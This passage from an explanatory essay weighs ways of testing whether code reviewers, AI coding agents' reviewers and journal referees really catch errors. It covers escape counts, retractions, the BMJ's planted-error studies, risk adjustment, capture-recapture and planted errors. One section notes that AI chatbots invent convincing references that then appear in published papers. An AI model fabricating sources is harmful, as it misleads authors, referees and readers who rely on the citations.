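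The team can avoid most of this by counting each fault against the year a reviewer approved it. This matters even without a burst, because about 40% of the kernel bugs developers fixed in 2024 and 2025 were more than two years old.

Sorting by approval date doesn't completely solve the problem. The new tool checks this year's changes in their first month, but it didn't check changes approved two years ago when they were that new. Comparing the two groups at one month will therefore make this year's reviewers look worse.

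### Have the tools found nearly everything?

If AI tools had already found most of the old bugs, *F* would be close to 1 for old code, and teams could judge past reviews much more confidently. Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, suggests checking the age of newly reported vulnerabilities. It should fall towards zero once the tools have found almost everything, because only new bugs should be left to find. When he wrote in April, neither the average age of curl's vulnerabilities nor the number of bug fixes had begun to fall.

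The average Stenberg uses would respond very slowly, because it includes every vulnerability reported in curl's history. There were 188 by late April, including eight newly reported with that month's release. If all eight flaws had been introduced just before they were found, an average age of eight years would have dropped by only about four months. The ages of the latest finds alone would be a better guide, but even those can rise just because the code is getting older. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes were closely correlated with the age of a project's code.

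It is also risky to conclude that no vulnerabilities remain because a tool finds none. In August 2026, Stenberg reported that Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had an empty list. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that his company's tool found six within days. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but the two leading tools' empty results come from Stenberg's post.

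Searches are also becoming routine. Mozilla plans to scan changes as developers add them to the code, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how curl joined a service through which Anthropic periodically scans important open-source projects. If such scans work well, teams may be able to judge a review within days. But the number of escapes will depend on when the scan runs. An error counts as an escape if the scan finds it the day after approval but not if it finds it the day before, even if the reviewer reads the code the same way.

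### The cost of waiting

Waiting longer makes an escape count more complete, but by then the team may no longer use the combination of author and reviewer that the count describes. Mozilla began its own AI search after February 2026 with one Claude model and had switched to a more capable one by April. A team that changes its coding agents as often could use several in the year it takes to find 90% of the faults. It would probably also have changed its tests, its instructions to the agents and the way it assigns reviewers.

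Research findings also arrive late. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues needed only 30 days of follow-up, but their paper appeared in September 2026, more than a year after the last merge it covered. The wait is often longer in scientific publishing, since a journal may take years to retract a paper.

Meanwhile, people and agents keep building on the approved work. If our developer continues to approve 40 pull requests every working day, they will approve about 10,000 more before the first day's batch is a year old. Many of these will call functions from the early changes or copy their structure. A design fault that would have taken an hour to fix in the first week may by then affect hundreds of files.

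An early count requires much less waiting but is less precise. In a month of 20 working days, the developer approves 800 changes. At 1.2 escapes per 100 changes, a one-month count would find about 10 escapes, consistent with an underlying rate of 0.6 to 2.3 per 100. After a year, the same changes would show about 29 escapes, consistent with a rate of 2.4 to 5.2 per 100. The highest rate in the early range is almost four times the lowest, compared with about twice in the later range.

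A team can estimate the eventual fault rate from the early figure if it knows what share of faults usually surfaces in the first month. If that share is 30%, an early figure of 1.2 faulty changes per 100 gives an eventual rate of 1.2 / 0.3, or 4. But if better monitoring has raised the share to 51% without the team noticing, the early figure will be about 2.0, and dividing it by 0.3 will give almost 7 when the eventual rate is still 4. To keep the share up to date, the team has to keep tracking older batches after acting on their early counts.

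For quick breakages, even a month may be longer than needed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the month's fixes came in the first week. A sudden rise in the first-week count is a good reason to look at the changes and how people reviewed them before hundreds more go through the same process.

An early count without escapes is much weaker evidence, especially about security. If the reviewers had let through 50 vulnerabilities of the kind Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, the team could expect only one to be discovered in the first month.

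## What do retractions reveal about peer review?

The nearest equivalent of a bug fix for a scientific paper is a retraction, though retractions are much rarer and usually slower. The BMJ's experiments with planted errors also provide better evidence about referees than we have about most code reviewers. Retractions and these experiments give very different impressions of the same journal.

### What a retraction is and who decides on it

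Publishers retract a paper to tell readers not to rely on it, but they usually leave it online, marked as retracted. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) distinguishes retraction from correction, which fixes a minor flaw that does not invalidate the findings, and from removal, which takes the paper off the publisher's site. Editors can publish an expression of concern if they suspect misconduct that has not yet been proved, according to *Visibility of retractions*.

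In a failed replication, another team repeats a study and gets a different result. The original paper normally stays in the record. The original result may have been a fluke, or the second team may have made a mistake or worked under different conditions. A referee usually can't predict any of this from the manuscript.

The authors, the journal's editor or publisher, or a third party can retract a paper, as Abritis explains in *An Investigation of Retracted Articles in the Biomedical Literature*. Authors alone issued 67 of the 114 retractions counted in *Characteristics of Retractions from Korean Medical Journals in the KoreaMed Database*, and editors alone issued 16. When retraction depends largely on authors, an error they refuse to admit may stay in the record long after other researchers notice it.

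### How common retractions are, and how late they come

Journals retract about one paper in a thousand. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, counted more than 49,000 retractions among nearly 42 million articles published between 2000 and 2024, or 11.8 per 10,000. The rate for papers published in 2022 was 42.6 per 10,000. Journals issued over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, over 10,000 in 2024 and over 9,000 in 2025.

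In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) used a broader index of 107 million works. They found that journals had retracted 0.12% of the papers published in 2021, and that the share had doubled about every 5.6 years since 1992. They left out later papers because the median retraction comes about two years after publication.

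The delay before retraction varies widely between publishers. Oppenlaender compared ten of them using the database of Retraction Watch, a blog that tracks retractions. The median delay was 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society that mostly retracts conference papers, 558 days at Elsevier, and 4.3 years at PLoS.

Worse refereeing can't explain most of the long-term rise. Of the 785,000 papers from 2000 that Zhou and colleagues counted, journals have retracted only 140, or 1.8 per 10,000, although readers have had 25 years to find problems. The rate for 2022 is already 24 times as high. In the earlier formula, if the catch rate falls from *c* to zero, the escape rate is multiplied by 1/(1 − *c*). For worse refereeing alone to produce a 24-fold rise, referees would have had to catch 96% of the relevant errors in 2000 and none in 2022. Most of the increase must therefore come from more bad papers,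 more people looking for them, or journals being more willing to retract.

### Misconduct and honest error

*Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications* (Fang, Steen and Casadevall, 2012) examined all 2,047 papers listed as retracted in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, as of May 2012. It attributed 67.4% of the retractions to misconduct and 21.3% to error. The 67.4% consists of fraud or suspected fraud (43.4%), duplicate publication (14.2%) and plagiarism (9.8%).

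An earlier count by Nath and colleagues, summarised in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, found nearly the opposite. Two newer counts, *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* (2025) and *Retractions in Rheumatology* (2026), are closer to Fang and colleagues' count.

| Retracted papers | Number | Misconduct | Error without misconduct |
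|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted 1982 to 2002 (Nath and colleagues) | 395 | 27.1% | 61.8% |
| In PubMed by May 2012 (Fang and colleagues) | 2,047 | 67.4% | 21.3% |
| By authors at Latin American institutions | 181 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| In rheumatology | 381 | 75.3% | 14.9% |

Misleading retraction notices probably explain part of the difference between the first two rows. Fang and colleagues also consulted news reports and the findings of the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations. As a result, they reclassified 118 of the 742 retractions in another earlier study from error to fraud. One notice mentioned only flaws in carrying out the experiments and analysing the data, but a Harvard investigation had found many instances of fabrication and falsification.

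The percentages also depend on what researchers count as misconduct. In the Latin American papers, misconduct more often involved ethical or legal problems than fabrication or falsification.

A single discovery can also lead to many retractions. Fang and colleagues found that 38 research groups, each with at least five retractions, accounted for 43.9% of the retractions for fraud or suspected fraud. When investigators find one fraudulent paper, they often go through the author's other work. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* reports that in 2011 journals retracted 69 papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt and his associates for fraud, on average 79.7 months after publication. Referees had approved these papers years earlier, and the retractions followed from a single scandal, so they should not be counted as 69 independent failures of review in 2011.

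### What a referee could have seen

Referees usually see a manuscript, not the laboratory's records. If an author invents plausible measurements and analyses them correctly, even a referee who checks every calculation may find nothing wrong.

Selective reporting can be just as hard to spot. Fang and colleagues describe a *Journal of Cell Biology* paper whose authors later wrote that one figure was incorrect. The Office of Research Integrity found that the first author had deliberately chosen an image that showed the desired result. A referee who saw only that image could not have known about the other images.

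The length of misconduct investigations also suggests that fraud is hard to establish. Investigations that the Office of Research Integrity concluded between 2001 and 2010 took more than 20 months on average, and some took over nine years. Papers retracted for fabrication or falsification had been in print for 46.8 months on average, compared with 26.0 months for those retracted for error.

A retraction for fabrication that even careful referees would rarely detect barely changes the odds that the review was nominal. Suppose a careful referee would detect the fabrication 5% of the time and a referee who hadn't read the paper never would. The failure to detect it multiplies the odds by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. An editor who had thought there was a 20% chance that the referee hadn't read the paper should raise it to about 21%.

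Some misconduct leaves visible traces. Oppenlaender found that 33% of PLoS's retractions cited duplicated images. A careful referee might notice the same image twice in one manuscript, but probably not an image copied from another paper. Plagiarism, cited in 30.8% of retractions across the ten publishers, is easier to find with software that compares texts than by close reading.

Retractions for honest error most closely resemble the defects that code review misses, but they are a minority of retractions, and referees could not have caught all of the errors behind them. If a laboratory unknowingly used a contaminated sample, the manuscript might contain no sign of it.

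### Journals that look harder retract more

Suppose two journals each publish 1,000 papers, including 20 that are bad enough to retract. One journal investigates every complaint and retracts ten papers, while the other ignores most complaints and retracts one. The first journal's retraction rate is ten times as high, even though referees at both journals let through the same number of bad papers.

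Publishers differ in how readily they retract papers. Oppenlaender found that IEEE, which announced a proactive approach to retractions in 2019, had retracted 17.7 papers per 10,000. The rate at ACM, a computing society, was 5.7 per 10,000. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", and its first retraction in the database dates from 2020, although its digital library opened in 1997. Because the two publishers' policies differ, the threefold gap in rates is not a reliable measure of how good their referees were. IEEE's figures are also hard to interpret because 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions came with little or no explanation.

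Highly cited journals tend to retract more papers. A study excerpted in Retraction Watch's *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013) suggests this is because they more often have clear policies on misconduct. Stronger oversight may also explain why retractions have increased over time. Fang and colleagues note that retractions first rose noticeably after the US government created an office for scientific integrity and passed a law protecting whistleblowers in 1989. In 2018, the journal *Science* analysed more than 18,000 retractions and also concluded that the increase might reflect more policing, as Taylor reports in *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers*.

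None of this proves that misconduct has stayed constant. Venturini and colleagues leave open whether research has become less honest or detection has improved, and their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How many papers should journals have retracted?

If journals miss most bad papers, the number of retractions is a poor guide to how many bad papers there are. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007), in *How many scientific papers should be retracted?*, tried to estimate the true number with a model that allows for differences in scrutiny. In their pessimistic scenario, journals should have retracted more than 100,000 papers. Five years later, PubMed listed 2,047 retractions. In that scenario, journals had retracted at most about 2% of the papers they should have.

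Researchers making such an estimate can't count undetected flawed papers directly. They have to infer the number from something they can observe, such as the higher retraction rates of prominent journals, and their answer depends heavily on how they explain those rates.

Suppose prominent journals retract 10 of every 10,000 papers and obscure ones retract 1, and that flawed papers are equally common in both. If readers of the prominent journals find every flawed paper, the obscure journals have 9 undetected flawed papers per 10,000. If those readers find only a tenth of the flawed papers, both kinds of journal published 100 per 10,000, and these same retraction rates imply that the obscure journals have 99 undetected, eleven times as many.

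Flawed papers may also be more common in some journals than in others. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large rewards for publishing in a prestigious journal could tempt scientists to rush their work or commit fraud. If so, the obscure journals in the example might contain few or no undiscovered frauds.

If the scrutiny explanation is right, prominent journals should retract papers sooner. Fang and colleagues found that they did so only for fraud, and that a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often scientists cite its papers, explained 1.4% of the variation in how long retractions took. This is some evidence that scrutiny isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because closer readers might report problems sooner and still have to wait for a long investigation.

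The claim that many retractions are missing is much better supported than the figure of 100,000. Fang and colleagues list several papers that had not been retracted by 2012 despite strong evidence of fraud or serious doubts about the data. Two of them reported on a trial of diet and heart disease. The *BMJ* and the *Lancet* had published expressions of concern about these two papers after the main author could not produce the original records.

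Cokol and colleagues compare a retraction to the recall of a faulty product. The analogy also suggests why retractions are a poor measure of review, since a manufacturer that never tests its products after selling them will recall few of them, even if many are faulty.

### Errors planted by the BMJ

Experiments at the BMJ measured the share of errors that reviewers catch, without relying on errors discovered after publication. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two of the errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

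The study mainly tested two proposed improvements, hiding the authors' identities from reviewers and asking reviewers to sign their reports. Neither significantly changed the number of errors reviewers found. The group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1.

Schroter and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Reviewers saw one paper before any training and two afterwards, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. They found about 30% of the major errors, and training made only a slight difference. The researchers warned editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, particularly those concerning the context of a study.

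The number of errors found also varied widely between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports an average of 2.58 errors for the first paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so many reviewers must have found one error or none, while others found five or more.

These counts may understate what reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford, recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had reviewed the paper with eight errors. She told the editors that it was unpublishable, named three fatal flaws, and offered to list more, but they never asked. Her review would have been a good reason to reject the paper, but in the experiment it would have counted as finding at most three of the eight errors.

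Journals also usually send a paper to more than one referee. If each referee independently found 29% of the errors, two would together find about 50% and three about 64%. The real figures are probably lower, because referees tend to spot the same errors, such as the biased randomisation in the BMJ's test papers.

The BMJ's low number of retractions doesn't show that its reviewers catch most major errors. Retraction Watch's *Cheers to 2025* reports that the journal had issued just 13 retractions since its first in 1989, yet its reviewers missed around 70% of the major errors in the experiment. Both can be true because most of the manuscripts a journal publishes don't contain nine major errors, editors reject many of the worst manuscripts, and many errors never lead to a retraction.

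The 13th retraction was of a clinical trial in patients with cardiac arrest, published in July 2024. An expert had raised concerns about its randomisation. It is hard to blame the referees for missing the problem. Most of the reviewers who didn't reject the test papers missed biased randomisation, even though it was the planted error that reviewers found most often, and the problem in the real trial may have been harder to see.

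A planted error gives a much clearer result than a retraction because the experimenter knows the error is there, knows who reviewed it, and learns immediately whether they found it. The experimenter can therefore measure *c* in the earlier formula without estimating *F* or *a*. The result applies only to the kinds of error the experimenter chose. The BMJ's planted errors were methodological, so its results don't show how often referees detect fabricated data.

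### Hindawi's mass retractions

Investigators examined the review process itself at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that the larger publisher Wiley acquired. Hindawi's retractions surged in 2022 and 2023 as it dealt with papers from *paper mills*, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers who want more publications.

By February 2026, Oppenlaender's data included 11,486 Hindawi retractions, or 3.2% of everything Hindawi had published since 1997. The publisher had produced less than 1% of the ten publishers' papers but accounted for a quarter of their retractions. Of its retractions, 92% cited problems with the results or conclusions, 90% cited the involvement of a third party, and 77% cited concerns about peer review.

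The 77% figure is much better evidence of bad review than an ordinary retraction, where one has to infer from an error that the referee may not have looked. At Hindawi, the publisher named the review as one of its reasons for retracting the paper. ACM did the same when it retracted 347 papers in a single quarter of 2021, after discovering that peer review at two conferences had been compromised.

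We can't learn from these cases how often honest referees skim. When a paper mill arranges for an accomplice to approve its manuscript, no independent referee reviews it, so asking honest referees to read more carefully won't help. When a publisher cites the same few reasons for retracting thousands of papers, it is also hard to know what went wrong in any one review.

The other 96.8% of Hindawi's papers are not necessarily sound. Some may have had equally poor reviews that investigators didn't examine or couldn't prove were inadequate. Before the investigations, many of the papers Hindawi later retracted would also have counted as successes of peer review.

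### Fabricated references in accepted papers

In 2025 and 2026, readers found that some peer-reviewed papers cited works that don't exist. AI chatbots are a common source of such references, because they can invent a paper with a convincing title, authors and journal. Unlike fabricated data, a fabricated reference is easy to check. Searching for 40 titles at 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes, and a referee needs no special knowledge to do it.

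A fabricated reference that survives review is strong evidence that nobody checked the reference list. Suppose a referee who looks up every reference would catch the fake 95% of the time, and one who doesn't would catch it 2% of the time, perhaps by knowing the field well. If the fake gets through, the odds that the referee didn't check are multiplied by 0.98/0.05, or about 20. An editor who began at even odds should now be about 95% sure that the referee didn't check.

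But this conclusion applies only to the reference list. A referee may spend a day on the proofs or the statistics and never look up a reference. Suppose only one careful referee in ten checks the references, and careful referees therefore catch the fake about 11% of the time. If nominal referees never catch it, a missed fake multiplies the odds that the review was nominal by only 1/0.89, or about 1.12. An editor who thought there was a 50% chance that the review was nominal should raise that to 53%.

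If a paper contains ten fabricated references, a referee who doesn't look up references will probably miss all ten for the same reason, so they aren't ten independent failures of review. They are stronger evidence about the author, who evidently didn't check the list and may have been just as careless with the data or the argument. That is a good reason to examine the whole paper again.

Editors should also check which version the referee saw, since authors sometimes add references in a final revision. How the paper uses the reference matters too. If a fake is one of six citations for a familiar fact in the introduction, a referee could easily have followed the argument without it. If the main proof depends on a theorem supposedly in the missing paper, a referee checking the proof should have wanted to read that theorem.

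## How can an escape count be made a fair test of review?

A software team can plant errors, as the BMJ did, to find out whether anyone reads its agents' pull requests, but it will usually start with the escapes it already records. Those escapes can support a fair comparison between two reviewers, or between this year's review and last year's, if the team sets the rules in advance and adjusts for risk. The team has to collect more data to measure the catch rate itself.

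### Rules to fix before counting

The team should write down what counts as an escape before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to excuse one colleague's bugs as changes of plan and count another's. One workable rule is to count a fault as an escape if a test shows it was already in the approved version and somebody found it within 90 days of the merge. The denominator is then the number of changes that a person approved and that merged at least 90 days ago. Changes that nobody approved go into a separate count. Whoever settles the doubtful cases shouldn't know who the reviewer was.

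An escape count can depend heavily on how an escape is defined. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's streaming service Prime Video, reports that about 5% of commits to production led to incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 0.2% of changes in one part of Meta caused a severe fault that affected users. We can infer almost nothing about the two companies' reviewers from this 25-fold gap, because the companies probably counted very different things. Comparisons are much safer within one project that uses one definition throughout.

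The Prime Video researchers started with 377 incident reports and kept only the changes they could confidently link to an incident, which left 149. Such a strict rule protects reviewers from false blame, but it probably also excludes many real escapes.

### Observed and expected escapes

To compare reviewers who handle different work, the team can divide each reviewer's escapes by the number expected from changes of similar risk. Suppose two reviewers have each approved 500 changes, and in the project's past records, 1% of low-risk changes, 4% of medium-risk changes and 12% of high-risk changes led to an escape within 90 days.

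| Risk | Past escape rate | First reviewer: changes | Expected escapes | Second reviewer: changes | Expected escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 300 | 3 | 450 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 4% | 150 | 6 | 40 | 1.6 |
| High | 12% | 50 | 6 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 500 | 15 | 500 | 7.3 |

If the first reviewer had 12 escapes and the second had 9, the first looks worse on raw rates (2.4% against 1.8%) but had fewer escapes than expected, with a ratio of 12/15, or 0.8. The second had more than expected, with a ratio of 9/7.3, or about 1.2. Neither ratio is precise, though. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 0.4 to 1.4, so luck could easily explain why that ratio is below 1.

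A ratio of 1 means only that the reviewer let through as many errors as the project's reviewers usually did. If those reviewers have always approved changes without reading them, a reviewer who does the same will also score about 1.

A team with enough data can replace the three bands with a statistical model that predicts the risk of each change. Meta's is called the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change). Abreu and colleagues describe an early version that used logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight, adds the weighted values into a total *z*, and converts *z* to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The model uses about a dozen predictors, chosen from almost 100, including how many files the change touches, how complex those files are, how many changes the author has made before, and whether the same file has been involved in an earlier incident. The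 sum of the probabilities for all of a reviewer's changes is the expected number of incidents.

This works only if the probabilities are realistic, and a model that ranks changes well may still get their probabilities badly wrong. Incidents were so rare at Meta that Abreu and colleagues trained their models on a sample with one incident-causing change for every five others. The real proportion was about one in 430. The difference doesn't matter for deciding which changes to hold back, but adding up the uncorrected probabilities would give far too many expected incidents. The simplest correction is to group past changes by score and use the actual escape rate in each group, as in the table.

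Risk scores also miss many of the changes that cause severe incidents. The 10% of changes that the regression rated riskiest caused 27.9% of these incidents. With a later version based on a language model, the figure was 42.3%, so more than half the incidents still came from the other 90% of changes. Changes with the same score can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty, so risk adjustment reduces confounding but doesn't remove it.

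*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes with little or no human review. Changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. This doesn't show that RADAR reviews better than people, because it selects changes that look safe. In the data Abreu and colleagues used to test a language model that scores changes for risk, the half with the lowest scores had only about an eighth of the incident rate of the other half. A fair test would compare the changes RADAR reviewed with changes that people reviewed and RADAR would also have accepted.

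Automation of this kind can also make the remaining human reviewers look worse. Suppose half of a team's changes are easy and have 1 escape per 100, while the other half have 5 per 100. Reviewers who handle all of them have an escape rate of 3%. If an automated system takes over the easy half, the reviewers' rate rises to 5%, even though they review the same way as before.

### Adjust for the risk at submission

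The team should measure risk on the version the author first submitted. A good reviewer may have the author simplify the change, split it up, or add a switch for turning it off, all of which lower the final risk score. If the team adjusts for that final score, it removes the benefit it is trying to measure.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 high-risk changes, which would normally lead to 12 escapes. She persuades their authors to rework 60 of them so thoroughly that they become low-risk. At the rates in the table, the 100 changes should now lead to about 5.4 escapes. Her ratio is 5.4/12, or 0.45, if the expected number is based on the risk at submission. If it is based on the final risk, the expected number is also 5.4, so her ratio is 1 and she gets no credit for the rework.

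Review can lower a change's measured risk, as happened in a randomised trial at Meta. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) took the riskiest 5% of changes and assigned about half to receive an additional reviewer and a warning if the author tried to merge without an expert's approval. In that group, 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Abreu and colleagues calculated their predictors when each change was merged, which is fine for predicting incidents but too late for judging the reviewer, because the review may already have affected the predictors. Adjusting for the number of revisions, the number of comments or the time under review has the same problem.

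### How many changes the comparison needs

To detect a difference between two escape rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of changes needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With 7.85, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. In each row below, the second rate is 1.5 times the first.

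| Escape rates | Changes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2% and 0.3% (near Meta's rate of severe incidents) | 39,000 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| 5% and 7.5% (near Prime Video's rate of incidents) | 1,500 |

Our developer, who approves 800 changes a month, would need almost five months to approve 3,800, followed by the 90-day wait. Comparing two reviewers requires 3,800 changes from each. The formula also assumes that the changes are independent, so the team needs more changes if, for example, an agent makes the same mistake in 30 pull requests. Most teams will therefore be able to compare large groups, such as all agent changes before and after a new review policy, but not individual reviewers.

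Severe incidents are rare, so a test that counts only them needs a much larger sample. Counting small bugs as well can reduce the sample needed, provided careful reviewers can catch those bugs. If most of the added bugs are trivial faults that nobody looks for in review, they will add noise but little information about the reviewer.

### A blind second review

A second review can estimate the catch rate without waiting for escapes. The team picks some changes at random and gives another reviewer the original submissions without the first reviewer's comments. The second reviewer needs the originals because the approved versions no longer contain the errors the first reviewer caught.

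Suppose the first reviewer found 12 errors in 100 such changes, the second found 10, and 6 were on both lists. The first reviewer caught 6 of the 10 errors that the second reviewer found. If that rate holds for all the errors, the first reviewer caught 60% of them, so there were 12/0.6 = 20 in total.

| | Second reviewer found | Second reviewer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found | 6 | 6 | 12 |
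| First reviewer missed | 4 | 4 (estimated) | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) traces its use in inspections to 1992. The basic Lincoln-Petersen formula multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap: 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

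A variant by Chapman adds 1 to each number and subtracts 1 at the end, which gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or 19.4. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated inspections by two people and found that Chapman's was the best of six methods for deciding whether to inspect the work again. Chapman's formula also works when the lists have nothing in common. In an example from *Context Engineering* (2026), the first check found no errors and the second found 12. The basic formula would divide by zero, while Chapman's gives a total of 12. That total is right only if the second check found every error, which is a strong assumption.

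If the second review gives a reliable estimate, the team can also work out how many missed errors its ordinary records pick up. In the example, the first review missed about 8 errors per 100 changes. If the team normally records 3.2 escapes per 100 changes, then developers are finding and correctly tracing 40% of the missed errors. (This should come from changes outside the sample, because the second reviewer's findings will be fixed before users meet them.)

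The main drawback is the time needed, since reviewing 100 changes again at 30 minutes each takes 50 hours. Someone also has to decide whether two comments describe the same error, and to remove false alarms because they would make the estimated total too high.

The result is still rough, because catching six of the ten errors the second reviewer found is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends reporting such a range with the estimate. If the second reviewer had found 100 errors and the first had caught 60 of them, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%, but at this error rate the second review would take about 500 hours.

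### Errors that both reviewers miss

Capture-recapture assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first missed as one the first found. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find. If the 100 changes also contained ten subtle errors that neither reviewer could have spotted, neither list would change. The estimated catch rate would still be 60%, but the true rate would be 12 out of 30, or 40%.

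In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested capture-recapture models on requirements documents that NASA staff had inspected. The models tended to underestimate the number of defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that capture-recapture underestimated the remaining faults. Underestimating the total makes the reviewers' catch rate look too high.

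The problem can be severe when both reviewers are the same AI model. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) removed 141 decisions from 47 software design documents. Farrag had scripted a conversation in which a developer and an AI agent agreed on these decisions. An AI model then reviewed each document three times, starting afresh each time and without seeing the conversation. It detected 79 of the omissions in all three reviews, 19 in one or two, and 43 in none. Its average catch rate was 62%.

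If a team had used two of these runs as its first and second reviews, each would have found about 88 omissions, with about 82 found by both. Capture-recapture would then have estimated a total of about 95 omissions and a catch rate of 93%. The true figures were 141 and 62%.

A better-informed second reviewer would have made the estimate far more accurate. When Farrag gave the model the conversation as well as the document, it found 95% of the omissions, including most of those it had never noticed without the conversation. If these reviews had been used as the second reviews, the estimated catch rate for the model without the conversation would have been 65% or 66%, close to the true 62%.

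For agent code, the second reviewer could similarly have the original request, the agent's session transcript, or long experience with that part of the program. Rerunning the AI that helped with the first review is a poor choice, even if it's cheap. If a person did the first review, an AI may miss different errors, but the team shouldn't assume so when that person relied on the AI's comments.

### Random assignment to deeper review

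A team can also choose changes at random for deeper review and compare their later escapes with those of the other changes. This shows whether more scrutiny prevents escapes, which has been hard to establish from project histories. But comparing two escape rates doesn't give the catch rate for either group.

The trial by Paraspatki and colleagues used this design on 15,794 changes over five weeks. Changes with the additional reviewer had about 6% more comments and 5% more revised versions, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. Reviewers spent only 1% more time looking at changes. The researchers note that these measures don't directly show whether review prevented defects or incidents, and they didn't report the number of incidents in each group.

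Even this large trial might not have settled the question. In the test data from Abreu and colleagues, the riskiest 5% of changes had an incident rate of about 0.9%. If the rate was the same in this trial, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the additional review only if that review prevented more than 40% of incidents.

Deeper review may persuade authors to abandon their worst changes, so the merged changes in the two groups may not be comparable. The team should therefore divide each group's escapes by the number of changes assigned to it, whether or not they were merged. It should also keep a change in its original group when a busy reviewer skips the deeper review.

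If a trial needs 3,800 changes in each group to tell 2% from 3%, and deeper review adds 30 minutes to each change in one group, the trial will take 1,900 extra reviewer hours. This may still be worthwhile for a large company deciding on a policy for every team, since the deeper reviews also catch errors.

### Routine planted errors

Testing reviewers with planted errors takes far fewer changes than counting escapes. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 60% of planted errors and someone who barely looks catches 10%. If the team plants ten errors, the careful reviewer will catch at least four about 95% of the time, and the other will do so about 1% of the time. With a difference this large, ten planted errors can tell two reviewers apart when thousands of approvals might not.

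Planted errors are hard to make realistic. According to Briand and colleagues, Mills first proposed planting errors to estimate how many remained in a program after testing, and Musa and colleagues objected that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. A team could reuse faults from its own history. It should include both faults that reviewers caught and faults that escaped, because the caught ones will tend to be easy to find and the escaped ones hard.

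Someone also has to decide whether a vague comment, such as "are you sure about this loop?", counts as finding the error. Farrag tested the AI judges that made these decisions by giving them descriptions of sham defects that weren't in the documents. The judges wrongly credited reviewers with finding 26 of 2,256 shams, about 1%. A team could use the same check on its own scoring.

Planted errors must never reach users, so the team needs to automatically block the merge of any change that still contains one. Reviewers should know that the team sometimes plants errors, though not when. Knowing this may make them read more carefully, which is good for users, but the measured catch rate may then not apply to reviewers elsewhere.

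### Records of time and comments

Reviewing time and comments cost almost nothing to collect. They can expose the most hurried approvals, but they can't supply a catch rate.

A lack of review comments is particularly easy to misread. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Bloomberg that submits small improvements to existing code. A team there merged 32 of 39 pull requests from the agent over three months, and 25 of the 32 drew no comments or other interaction beyond the required review. The typical pull request changed 37 lines, often to satisfy an automated style rule, so a careful reviewer may have had nothing to say.

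| Method | What it supplies | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second review | Estimates of the catch rate and the number of errors submitted | A second reading of every sampled change | Shared blind spots inflate the catch rate |
| Random assignment | The effect of deeper review on escapes | Thousands of deeper reviews and a wait for escapes | Doesn't give the catch rate |
| Planted errors | The catch rate for the kinds of error planted | Writing and scoring realistic errors | Real errors may be harder to find |
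| Time and comments | Signs that someone looked at the change | Very little | Doesn't show what the reviewer missed |

A team like our developer's would probably make the best use of limited time by planting a few dozen errors and occasionally doing a second review. The team can keep counting escapes to check whether the kinds of error it plants resemble the ones users find.

### When the count affects people's careers

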